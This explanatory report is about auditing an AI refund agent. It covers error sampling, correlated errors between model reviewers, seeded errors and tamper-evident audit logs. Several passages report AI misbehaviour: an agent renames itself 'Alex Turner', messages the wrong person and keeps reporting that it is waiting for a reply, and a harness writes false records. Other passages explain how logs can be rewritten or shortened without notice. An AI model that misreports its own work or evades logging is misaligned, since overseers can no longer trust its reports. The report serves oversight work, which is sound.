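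A second review can bias the error count even when everyone is honest. Suppose 60 of 1,000 cases contain an error. The first reviewer finds 50 of them, misses 10, and marks 10 correct cases as errors. The reported total is 60, which happens to be right. If a careful colleague then rechecks only the 60 marked cases, the 10 false errors disappear and the total falls to 50. To avoid this, the colleague would also have to recheck cases the first reviewer passed. USDA guidance accordingly bars reviewers from following a different procedure once they have identified an error.

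The federal re-examination should have exposed the problem. OIG randomly selected 60 federal re-reviews and found that none was fully independent, because the states had sent only part of each case file. It judged 27 of the 60 faulty. FNS pointed out that 60 was less than 2 percent of the cases. But if the 60 are treated as a simple random sample, the share of faulty re-reviews was probably between about a third and 58 percent, which is serious even at the lower end.

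The correction formula cannot help if the second reviewer sees only what the first one passes on. When federal reviewers agree with the state on every case, *y* equals *x* and *b* equals 1, so the formula returns the state's own figure. Wisconsin admitted, among other things, that it had left verifying information out of the documents it gave USDA. An outside expert who checks the retailer's reviews should therefore get the original evidence from the systems that hold it.

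USDA found data problems in 42 of the 53 state agencies and, according to its *SNAP Payment Error Rates*, could not calculate a national payment error rate for fiscal year 2015. It also suspended the rates for 2016 and introduced regular checks of the states' review procedures (USDA, 2018).

In June 2026, USDA (2026) announced the latest national rate, 10.62 percent for fiscal year 2025. Too much else has changed since 2013 to attribute the increase to more honest reviews. The incentive to understate errors has probably grown, because states with a rate of 6 percent or more will have to pay between 5 and 15 percent of their benefit costs, in most cases from as early as October 2027. Such a system can also be slow. Fiscal year 2025 began in October 2024, so the official rate appeared more than 20 months after the first decisions it covers.

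### Why complaints and appeals miss most errors

Waiting for complaints and counting how many are justified would be cheaper, but Michigan's experience with automated fraud findings suggests that this can miss most errors. The state's unemployment agency processed benefit claims with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which was conventional software. Between October 2013 and August 2015, MiDAS issued fraud findings against tens of thousands of people, often without any employee looking at the case.

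The agency later re-examined every unappealed fraud finding from this period. The final figures come from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), and the total number of reversals comes from the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*.

| Who made the original finding | Findings re-examined | Share reversed |
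|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% (43,928 findings) |

Appeals had resolved only 4,955 fraud findings from the same period. Even if all of those appeals had succeeded, they would have revealed about a tenth of the wrong findings. The people affected had strong reasons to object because the findings carried penalties, and the agency later had to refund more than $20.8 million. A customer who has lost a $40 refund has much less reason to pursue it.

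Appeals are also a poor guide to the error rate. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed 41 percent of all the agency's decisions that came before them. Some of these cases didn't involve fraud, and people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the figure can't be compared directly with the 85 percent. An operator therefore can't assume that its own appeals will overstate or understate the error rate.

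The 93 percent error rate that news reports often give for MiDAS comes from an earlier stage of the review, when the agency had examined 22,427 of about 53,600 cases (Associated Press, 2017). If those cases were all among the 40,195 in the final count, the agency reversed only about 75 percent of the rest. The first cases an organisation reviews may not be typical, so it should select cases at random.

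According to the agency, most of the reversals involved people who had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud, so a reversal in these cases did not mean that the person owed nothing. The agency reviewed its own decisions, and nobody outside it checked a sample of the results the way federal staff check SNAP reviews.

Even so, the error rate was so high that a tiny random sample would have exposed it, yet the practice continued for almost two years. By the formula above, a sample of two of the computer's findings would have had a better than 95 percent chance of including a wrong one, and a sample of six would have been enough for the findings that involved an investigator.

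The reviewers would have had to return to the original evidence, however. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim results for the cases that involved staff. In 72 percent of the reversals, one reason was that the agency had averaged the wages in employers' quarterly reports. Suppose a worker earned 6,500 dollars in the first half of a quarter and then lost the job. Averaging those wages over 13 weeks gives 500 dollars a week, even for the weeks when the worker correctly reported no pay. A reviewer who saw only the weekly average would have confirmed the fraud accusation.

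### Outcomes that a refusal hides

Re-examining a refusal shows whether the agent applied the policy correctly to the evidence it had, but may not show whether the customer was telling the truth. When the agent grants a refund for a kettle reported as faulty, the customer sends the kettle back and the warehouse can test it. After a refusal, the customer keeps the kettle, so the warehouse can't check the claim.

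Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It arises when one possible decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the examples of lending, bail and hiring. A bank only learns whether a borrower repays if it makes the loan, a court only learns whether a defendant reoffends if it grants bail, and an employer only learns how well a candidate works if it hires them.

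The retailer's agent could therefore be right about nearly all the refunds it grants and still refuse many honest customers. If the warehouse finds that 98 percent of returned items were faulty, the agent rarely pays for working goods. This could be because it judges well or because it refuses everyone whose photographs leave any doubt.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard methods of predicting the missing outcomes from the granted cases often fail, even when the data contain everything the decision-maker saw. These methods include giving more weight to the granted cases that most resemble the refusals. If the agent refuses every request that lacks a photograph, for example, there are no granted requests without photographs to learn from. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic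 Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates only by assuming that similar cases exist among both the granted and the refused requests and that, among cases with the same recorded details, the decision was unrelated to the outcome.

Another approach uses differences between decision-makers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that one official might refuse a person whom another would have accepted. If cases reach officials roughly at random, the outcomes of people a lenient official accepts provide information about people a strict one would have refused. An operator that replaces its staff with a single AI agent loses this variation, because the same model decides every case.

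Experts can also estimate what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients whose treatment made it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. It scores a model against known outcomes where they exist and otherwise against doctors' judgements, which it acknowledges are imperfect. For the retailer, an experienced technician might be able to tell from a photograph whether a kettle is probably faulty.

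The most direct remedy is a random hold-out, in which the operator reverses a small random share of refusals and observes what happens. The retailer might pay 100 of the 10,000 claims it refuses each month, ask the customers to return the goods, and have the warehouse test them. If 12 of the 100 items were faulty, probably between 6 and 20 percent of all refused customers had faulty items, or roughly 600 to 2,000 people a month. This would be much more than the 300 wrong refusals reviewers could find in the documents, and would suggest that the retailer's standard of proof is too strict.

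A program should choose the hold-outs only after the agent has decided to refuse, or the retailer won't know which refusals they represent. At an average refund of 50 dollars, 100 hold-outs a month cost the retailer up to 5,000 dollars, minus the value of the returned goods and any refunds it owed anyway. Customers who learn that the retailer pays some refused requests at random may exploit this, for instance by submitting the same request repeatedly, so the program should select each customer at most once and ignore repeated requests.

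Hold-outs also treat similar people differently by chance. This is fairly easy to defend when it only means that some customers receive money they would not otherwise have had. It is harder to defend when the decision protects someone. A court that released defendants at random to test its judgement would expose other people to the risk of crime, and a bank that lent to people it expected to default could leave them in debt. A public agency may have no legal power to pay benefits to someone it has found ineligible.

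The opposite experiment, refusing a random share of valid requests, would deny people what they are owed. It is also unnecessary, because operators can already see the outcomes of granted requests. Operators can make ordinary hold-outs less risky by limiting them to cases where a wrong grant does little harm, such as refunds under 100 dollars, but the results then apply only to those cases.

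## Choosing reviewers and measuring what they miss

A sample of 299 decisions is large enough to reveal a 1 percent error rate only if the reviewer recognises every wrong decision in it. The retailer could ask an employee, an outside expert or a second language model to decide the sampled cases again, but each will sometimes make the same mistake as the agent. The error then stays hidden because the two decisions agree, so a second opinion helps only where the reviewer's errors differ from the agent's.

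### The conditional miss rate

The conditional miss rate is the chance that the reviewer accepts a case given that the system got it wrong. It can be far higher than the reviewer's overall miss rate, which also covers the many cases the system got right.

Of the retailer's 40,000 requests, 30,200 were valid. The agent paid 29,900 of these and wrongly refused 300. Suppose the retailer tries out a second model on all the valid requests, and it wrongly refuses 604 of them, or 2 percent. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the second would repeat about 6 of the agent's 300 wrong refusals and expose the other 294. But both models may struggle with the same requests, such as those with blurred photographs, and then the results could look like this:

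| Valid requests | Number | Second model also refuses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid by the agent | 29,900 | 424 | 1.4% |
| Wrongly refused by the agent | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| All | 30,200 | 604 | 2% |

The second model catches only 120 of the 300 errors, so its conditional miss rate is 60 percent, thirty times the overall rate. Its supplier could still truthfully say that the model decides 98 percent of valid requests correctly.

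A less accurate reviewer can be the better choice. A reviewer that wrongly refuses 10 percent of valid requests, but is no more likely to do so where the agent was wrong, would expose 270 of the 300. However, it would raise about 3,000 false alarms if it also reviewed all the agent's payments.

### How often models make the same mistakes

When two language models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would produce. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this for pairs of models on two public leaderboards. On Helm, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer on about 60 percent of the questions both models got wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have agreed a third of the time. On the other leaderboard, which had 349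 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42 percent and about 13 percent.

Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models, even when different companies had built them. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models. The researchers found a similar pattern when 20 models rated how well 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions matched.

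The retailer needs to know the reviewer's conditional miss rate, which is how often the reviewer is wrong in the cases the agent got wrong. The 60 percent doesn't measure this, because it leaves out the questions that only one of the models got wrong. A decision to pay or refuse a refund also has only one wrong answer, so the agent and the reviewer always agree when both are wrong.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave several models the same evidence on 300 factual claims and asked whether it supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. Their results can be used to calculate how often one model repeats another's errors. Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, which come from different developers, were each wrong on about 47 percent of the claims. But Gemma was wrong on about 88 percent of the claims that Qwen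 got wrong, nearly always with the same verdict. A smaller Qwen model repeated only about 62 percent of the larger Qwen's errors, even though they belong to the same family.

One claim shows how two unrelated models can make the same mistake. It named two men jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. Gemma and the larger Qwen model both called the evidence insufficient, as the instructions literally required, while the smaller Qwen model accepted the claim, as the human fact-checkers had. A retailer's agent and reviewer could also make the same mistake if both were given the same badly worded refund policy. The experiment used compressed models with their reasoning switched off, and its instructions were developed on the smaller model, so other settings may give different figures.

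A reviewer that works differently may still make the same errors. TypeSafe's Jev is a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared it with three ordinary language models at scoring essays, dialogues and other texts that people had already rated. They then checked how the language models had scored 84 items on which Jev had made errors with especially high confidence. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96 percent) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50 percent expected if the errors were unrelated.

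Some of these may not be clear errors, because the human raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 items that more than one person rated. Still, the overlap limits a common way of saving money, in which a cheap model judges every case first and passes on only those where it has low confidence. With Jev as the cheap model and the three language models as the second stage, this method beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. The cases that Jev got wrong with high confidence never reached the second stage, and most would have received the same wrong answer there.

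Two other studies found larger differences between models. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked models whether research reports and records of coding agents' work met specific requirements, and compared the answers with human labels. The sets of errors made by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1 percent on the reports and 20.6 percent on the coding records.

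These overlaps are less reassuring than they look. Overlap is usually defined as the errors two models share, divided by all the errors either one made. If that definition applies here, two equally accurate models with a 16.1 percent overlap each repeat about 28 percent of the other's errors (2 × 0.161 / 1.161). The three models were wrong on only about 7 percent of the report questions overall.

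Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. A fresh session of Claude found 56 of them and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, so together they found 85. Two sessions of Claude together found only 64, but two sessions of GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4's ability may explain much of the gain. Claude found 56 in its best run, and 37 and 29 in the other two. A program matched the findings to the planted errors, and nobody checked its matches by hand.

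The table puts these results on a common scale. The figures are calculated from the published counts and scores and are approximate.

| Study | Reviewing model | Wrong overall | Wrong where the other model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlíček and colleagues | Gemma 31B, compared with Qwen 27B | 47% | 88% |
| Pavlíček and colleagues | Qwen 9B, compared with Qwen 27B | 37% | 62% |
| Song | GPT-5.4, compared with Claude Opus 4.6 | 57% | 69% |
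| Peng and colleagues, coding records | Three leading models, compared in pairs | 13% | 34% |
| Peng and colleagues, research reports | Three leading models, compared in pairs | 7% | 28% |

In every row, the reviewing model does worse on the cases the other model got wrong. How much worse varies between studies, and knowing which company developed a model doesn't reliably predict it. Whether the model tends to be too strict or too lenient may be a better guide. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while Gemini and Claude tended to be too lenient. An agent that refuses too readily probably needs a reviewer that leans towards paying, and the retailer can find one by testing several models on cases it knows the agent got wrong.

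Asking the same model repeatedly helps less. Peng and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes. Further votes even out random variation but cannot correct a mistake the model makes every time.

### A different model or different evidence

Using a different model as the reviewer doesn't correct errors in the material that both models read. If the agent's summary leaves out part of what the customer wrote, a fresh instance of the agent's own model that reads the original messages is more likely to find the mistake than a different model that reads only the summary.

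Agents often have the evidence they need but don't use it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72 percent of them, the record contradicted a mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. Claude, a language model, classified the runs and rated its confidence as high for only 38 of them.

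They also describe an agent that had to get information from a colleague called Alex Turner through a simulated company's chat. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A reviewer with the full record could see the renamed account and the wrong recipient, but one who read only the agent's reports would think Alex Turner had received the question and not yet answered.

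In the other 28 percent of runs, nothing in the record contradicted the mistake before the failure. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would have needed an independent source outside the record, just as the retailer needs the carrier's delivery date when the agent has misread the order.

Reviewers may also decide without adequate evidence. In a second test, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant evidence and left only passages that fact-checkers had written for other claims. The larger Qwen model still supported or refuted 21 of the 300 claims, and the smaller one 43. When several copies of the smaller model checked one another, they rejected the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, citing a passage about a prank website called React 365.

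The retailer should therefore let reviewers answer "cannot tell" and have them note which documents they based each decision on. If the reviewer is a model, its tool calls will show whether it opened those documents.

### Human reviewers

People often repeat a system's mistakes because they see its answer first. The same problem occurs in hospitals, many of which require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a research review, summarises an observational study of these checks by Westbrook and colleagues. Nurses carried out more than 90 percent of the required checks, but only about 1 percent of the checks were fully independent. Most were "primed", meaning the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse's review. Primed checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

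An observational study can show little about how well independent checks work when so few are done. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the comparative studies in that review did not define independent checking or measure whether nurses did it.

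A rule that requires two signatures can produce primed checks. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, describes nurses who primed each other to satisfy such a rule when they lacked the staff and time for separate checks. Some also thought a full check unnecessary for familiar medicines. One nurse said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". An employee who has approved 200 of the agent's refusals in a row may well think the next one doesn't need a full check either.

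In an independent check, the second nurse compares the prepared medicine with the original order before looking at the first nurse's check. The retailer's reviewers follow the same sequence.

Independent reviewers can still miss errors because errors are rare. Wolfe and colleagues studied this by having people search images for a target, for example in a simulated baggage check. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, cutting the share of images with a target from 50 to 1 percent raised the share of targets that people missed from 7 to 30 percent. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that the effect also occurs in radiologists and airport security officers, so training does not remove it.

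When targets are rare, people become less willing to report one and quicker to answer "absent". They also look at fewer objects in each image, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. A newer explanation, from *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, is that attention drifts when people seldom find anything.

About one in 300 of the agent's payments is wrong. Cancer is roughly as rare in North American breast screening, where *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cases per 1,000 women. Reading refund requests is a different task from searching images, so miss rates from breast screening may not apply to people reviewing refunds.

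The retailer can probably reduce the problem by having reviewers decide each case themselves, rather than showing them the agent's payments and asking whether each one is wrong. The answer to that question will nearly always be no. If reviewers decide the shuffled samples of 600 payments and 600 refusals, they will answer "pay" and "refuse" about equally often. The errors are still as rare, but reviewers are no longer searching for something they hardly ever see.

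Other remedies have mostly disappointed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe's group tried, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only one improved the detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. It used short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly. In the breast screening study, inserting extra test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image. Planted errors are therefore more dependable for measuring reviewers than for keeping them alert.

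### Measuring detection with seeded errors

A seeded error is a known error that the operator plants to measure a check's detection rate, the share of real errors that the check finds. Suppose the retailer plants 50 wrong decisions among the cases its reviewers receive, and the reviewers find 35 of them. The detection rate is 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 56 to 81 percent. With 200 seeded errors and the same rate, the interval would narrow to about 63 to 76 percent.

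The choice of seeded errors matters at least as much as their number. The easiest way to make one is to copy a random request that the agent correctly paid and change the recorded decision to a refusal. But most requests are easy, so a reviewer will usually see that the retailer should have paid. The second model from the earlier example wrongly refuses only 1.4 percent of the requests the agent paid, so it would find about 49 of 50 such errors, but it finds only 40 percent of the agent's real wrong refusals. Random seeding therefore comes close to measuring the overall miss rate, when the retailer needs the conditional one.

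*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) reports two tests with planted errors and very different results. In one, experts certified computer templates that generate engineering problems, without being told which templates had planted defects. They rejected the defective templates in all 60 readings. In the other, the researchers planted 60 misstated rules in solutions that still reached the correct answer. Their programmed checks flagged none of these, and each of the four language models they tried as judges recognised about a third at most.

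Detection rates can also vary by kind of error within a single exercise. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff looked for errors and hazards in a simulated drug room. They typically found or avoided 6 of the 8. While 95 percent drew up the correct volume, only 55 percent noticed a documented allergy and 63 percent an expired drug. The retailer should calculate a separate detection rate for each kind of error, because an average could hide a kind that reviewers almost always miss.

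The best seeded errors are probably the agent's own past mistakes, confirmed by complaints, expert reviews or reconciliation. They come from cases that are hard for the agent, so they give a more realistic conditional miss rate. They leave out any kind of mistake that nobody has ever discovered, so the true miss rate may be higher.

The retailer can plant errors without affecting any customer by working only with copies:

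1. Choose closed cases whose correct outcome is certain, and correct any real mistake in the customer's favour first.
2. Copy each case, replace the customer's personal details, and update the dates so that the copy resembles a current request.
3. Attach the agent's original wrong decision, or a new one that resembles mistakes the agent has made.
4. Add the copies to the review queue only. Keep them out of the systems that the agent reads or that can send payments and messages.
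5. Have someone outside the review team keep the list of seeded cases. Tell the reviewers that the queue contains some, but not which.
6. Remove the seeded cases before anyone contacts customers, issues corrections or calculates the agent's error rate.

Reconciliation needs its own test. The retailer can delete some payments from a copy of the processor's file, duplicate others, and check whether the matching program lists every change. To test the whole chain from request to bank account, employees can place orders through test accounts and have the refunds sent to company cards, so that a failed or duplicated refund costs no customer money.

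### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Two reviewers can also estimate the number of errors without any planted ones. They examine the same cases without seeing each other's work, and someone confirms each error they report. Suppose the first reviewer finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The second reviewer found 20 of the first reviewer's 40, which suggests a detection rate of 50 percent. If the second reviewer found half of all the errors, and that half came to 30, the total is 60:

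*N* = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the reviewers found 50 different errors (40 + 30 − 20) out of an estimated 60, so about 10 remain. Given chance alone, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 70.

The calculation assumes that an error the first reviewer missed is no harder for the second to find than any other. If both miss the same cases, the estimate is too low. Suppose there were really 100 errors, and neither reviewer could see 40 of them because both relied on the agent's summaries. Their lists would be the same as if only the other 60 existed, so the estimate would still be 60.

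Song's experiment, which used 150 planted errors, shows how large the gap can be. Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, which gives an estimated total of 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102. An operator using this method would have concluded that the two models had missed about 17 errors between them, when they had missed 65.

The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer is good at spotting misread dates and the other at spotting misread photographs, their lists will barely overlap even if together they have found nearly everything. But reviewers who miss the same errors seem more common, at least among language models, so the retailer should usually treat the estimate as a minimum. Reviewers who work from different evidence, such as one who reads the customer's messages and another who inspects the returned goods, are less likely to miss the same cases.

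### Correcting the error rate for missed errors

Once the retailer knows its reviewers' detection rate, it can correct the error rate it estimates from its sample. Of the 600 refusals in the sample, 18 are wrong, and reviewers with a detection rate of 70 percent find about 13. Without a correction, the retailer would conclude that 2.2 percent of all refusals (13/600) are wrong, or 217 a month. Dividing that rate by 0.70 gives 3.1 percent, or 310 a month, close to the true figure of 300.

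The corrected figure is uncertain because the detection rate is itself an estimate. The rate's confidence interval runs from 56 to 81 percent, which puts the corrected figure between about 270 and 390 wrong refusals a month. The small number of errors in the sample widens this range further.

If reviewers also mark some correct decisions as wrong, the retailer has to allow for that too. Let *p* be the true error rate, *s* the detection rate, and *f* the share of correct decisions that reviewers mark as wrong. The share of all decisions that they mark as wrong is then

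*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

and solving for the true error rate gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For example, if *f* is 2 percent, the reviewers mark about 12 correct refusals as wrong in addition to the 13 real errors. They report 25 errors in 600 refusals, or 4.2 percent. The formula gives (0.0417 − 0.02) / (0.70 − 0.02), or about 3.2 percent.

This formula works poorly when errors are very rare. A sample of 600 payments contains about 2 wrong ones, and the same reviewers would raise about 12 false alarms. If the retailer believed the false alarm rate was 2.5 percent when it was really 2 percent, the formula would give a negative error rate. It is safer to have someone check each reported error against the original evidence, then divide the number confirmed by the detection rate.

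This arithmetic can't correct for unrealistic seeded errors. In the earlier example, the second model found only 120 of the agent's 300 wrong refusals. If the retailer had measured the model's detection rate with randomly chosen requests, it would have divided 120 by 0.986 and concluded that the agent had made about 122 wrong refusals.

A detection rate also applies only to the reviewer and system that the operator tested together. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade another, the grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models by rejecting correct answers to questions it had got wrong itself. They recommend calibrating each pair of models against known answers. The retailer should repeat its test when the vendor changes the agent's model, even if the reviewers stay the same,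 because they may be less likely to notice the new model's mistakes.

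## Keeping an audit trail that can itself be checked

A reviewer may open a refund case several weeks after the decision, when the retailer may have changed its policy and the vendor may have replaced the model. Each entry in the audit trail therefore has to contain enough to reconstruct the decision. The retailer also needs to know whether anyone has altered the trail and whether anything is missing from it. Cryptography is good at revealing alterations but does little to reveal omissions.

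### What each entry should contain

The table shows what the retailer might record for a 40-dollar refund.

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Request 20417, attempt 1 | Matching the entry with the processor's file and telling a retry from a new refund |
| Exact arguments | Refund 40.00 dollars for order 5518 to the card ending 2291 | Comparing the instruction with the order |
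| Inputs relied on | The customer's message, the order and the carrier's delivery date, each with its version | Deciding the case again from the same evidence |
| Authority | Refund policy version 7, with no manager's approval required below 200 dollars | Checking that the agent was allowed to pay |
| Software and model version | Versions of the harness, the model and its instructions | Finding other affected cases if one version proves faulty |
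| Time | 14 March, 10:02:11, universal time | Putting events in order |
| Result read back | The processor's status two days later: completed, 40.00 dollars | Checking that the payment went through |

The result arrives after the harness has written the original entry. The retailer should add the result as a new entry with the same identifier, so nobody needs to edit an old one.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar list. It records the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran, which would show when a model proposed one refund and the harness sent two. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because some vendors forbid customers to log it. Investigators probably lose little without it, because a model's explanation may not reflect what caused its decision.

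Separate fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated logs and looked for the one entry in which a particular safety rule had evaluated a destructive command. A text search returned 79 entries, while a search of the relevant field returned only that one. They designed both the failures and the searches, so the advantage in a real investigation may be smaller.

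The entry should identify the exact version of each document the agent used, and tie the agent's statements to the run that produced them. Otherwise an entry can pair a genuine citation with a genuine log from a different run. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACTIONS WITH RECEIPTS* by swapping parts between valid records 1,280 times. Their design, which binds each claim to its source and run, detected 1,275 of the swaps. Keeping the citation and the log as separate records exposed only 18 percent of the swaps that moved a claim from one answer to another.

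A valid record of this kind shows which document the agent cited, but not whether the document supports the claim. A simple test for shared words accepted all 16 claims that Hu and colleagues wrote to defeat it. Their design also assumes that the recording software records events accurately.

### A hash chain with three entries

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data. The same data always produces the same hash, and with a good method any change to the data produces a different hash. In a hash chain, the program calculates each entry's hash from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash, so every hash depends on all the entries before it.

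Real systems use methods such as SHA-256, which are too laborious to work through by hand. A toy method shows the principle. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the order number and the amount in dollars, and keeps the last four digits. The first entry has no previous hash, so the method uses 0.

| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order 5518, 40 dollars | 31 × 0 + 5,518 + 40 = 5,558 | 5558 |
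| 2 | Order 5521, 25 dollars | 31 × 5,558 + 5,521 + 25 = 177,844 | 7844 |
| 3 | Order 5530, 60 dollars | 31 × 7,844 + 5,530 + 60 = 248,754 | 8754 |

Suppose someone later changes the second refund from 25 to 250 dollars. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 178,069, and therefore a hash of 8069, but the log contains 7844. The person could replace the stored hash with 8069, but the third entry's hash would then have to change from 8754 to 5729, so hiding one edit means recalculating every hash after it.

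Someone can easily cheat the toy method by adding a dollar to the amount and subtracting one from the order number, which leaves the hash unchanged. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different entries with the same SHA-256 hash.

### What the chain cannot reveal

A person with full control of the log can recalculate the later hashes. The new chain is consistent and ends in 5729, and nothing in it shows that the second refund was ever 25 dollars. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes this limit in its own software, which screens genome-editing plans and keeps a hash-chained log. The chain can expose accidental damage and edits by people with limited access, but not a rewrite by an administrator. Including a secret key in each calculation helps against someone who can write to the log but doesn't have the key, though not if the harness both writes the log and holds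 the key.

Removing the end of the log is even easier. If someone deletes the third entry, the first two still form a valid chain, which ends in 7844. Ali and colleagues point out that cutting a valid chain short always leaves a valid chain, so a shortened log looks the same as one that was never longer.

Bindschaedler and colleagues changed or deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The hash chain alone exposed every edit and deletion except those at the last entry, which no later entry depended on. Storing a separate set of hashes for each batch of 100 entries exposed those too. These results apply to an attacker who does not recalculate the chain.

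A hash chain also cannot reveal an event that the harness never recorded. If the agent pays a fourth refund and the harness writes no entry for it, the chain of three entries remains valid. The chain is also valid if the first refund never reached the customer, because each hash depends only on what the entry contains. If the retailer put its whole month's log in a hash chain, every hash would be correct even though the log includes the 120 refunds that were never paid and omits the 60 duplicate payments.

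A hash chain protects a log's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed an entry since its creation, but it does not ensure that the log is complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their recorder does not aim for completeness.

Dai and colleagues showed that a hash chain can verify records that were false when written. They added one to aider, a harness for programming tasks, and made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain verified on all 28 records. None of the sixteen frameworks in their audit offers more protection than a hash chain, and only one calculates even a checksum over its log.

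### Checkpoints outside the operator's control

The retailer can expose a rewritten or shortened log by regularly giving someone outside the company the latest hash and the number of entries. Suppose its accountant has noted "3 entries, 8754". The rewritten chain doesn't match because it ends in 5729, and the shortened one doesn't match because it has only two entries.

An outside checkpoint can also expose an operator that keeps two versions of its log and shows each to a different auditor. Both versions can have valid chains, so an auditor who sees only one has no reason to doubt it. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, only the configuration with outside checkpoints detected this.

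A checkpoint protects only the entries made before it. The retailer's agent makes about 1,330 decisions a day, so a checkpoint after every 100 entries would come roughly every 1.8 hours. An intruder who took control just before a checkpoint could rewrite nearly two hours of records. A checkpoint after every 10 entries would reduce this to about 11 minutes.

Sending the hash to an accountant costs almost nothing. The retailer could instead pay a timestamping authority (a company that signs the hash together with the time) or use a transparency log (a public list that accepts additions but no changes). Both sides in a dispute have to trust whoever provides the service, which is easiest if they agree on a provider in advance.

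Bindschaedler and colleagues put their checkpoints on a public blockchain for cases in which the parties have no such agreement. They projected that 100,000 entries, with one checkpoint per 100, would cost 6,885 dollars on Ethereum and 2.30 dollars on a cheaper network built on top of it. At those prices, which fluctuate, the retailer's 40,000 monthly decisions would cost about 2,750 dollars on Ethereum and less than one dollar on the cheaper network. For internal audits, the researchers think a hash chain is enough if it is kept on storage that nobody can overwrite. The public blockchain holds only hashes, so if the retailer loses the entries, it can prove that a log existed but not what was in it.

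Producing the records takes little time and storage. The complete system took a median of 48 millionths of a second per entry and stored each entry in 512 bytes, or about 20 megabytes for 40,000 entries. Most of the test data was simulated, with 38 real events from a coding agent as a further check.

### Numbering events so that gaps show

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes that recorders outside AI agents log calls to models and tools, messages between agents, changes to the agents' memory and the delegation of tasks. Each recorder would number its entries in order, so that a gap in the numbers would reveal a missing entry. For example, if the recorder for tool calls numbers three refunds 1041, 1042 and 1043, but the log contains only the first and last, then entry 1042 is missing.

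The harness must not assign these numbers itself, because it could leave out a refund and give its number to the next refund. If the latest entry is missing, no gap appears until another entry follows, so the outside checkpoint should include the highest number issued.

For the retailer, the obvious recorder is a gateway between the agent and the payment processor, which the retailer can set up without the processor's help. The retailer has to keep the processor's password in the gateway and out of the agent's reach, which may require the vendor to change how its harness connects. The retailer must also decide whether to stop refunds when the gateway fails. If refunds continue, the log will be incomplete for that period.

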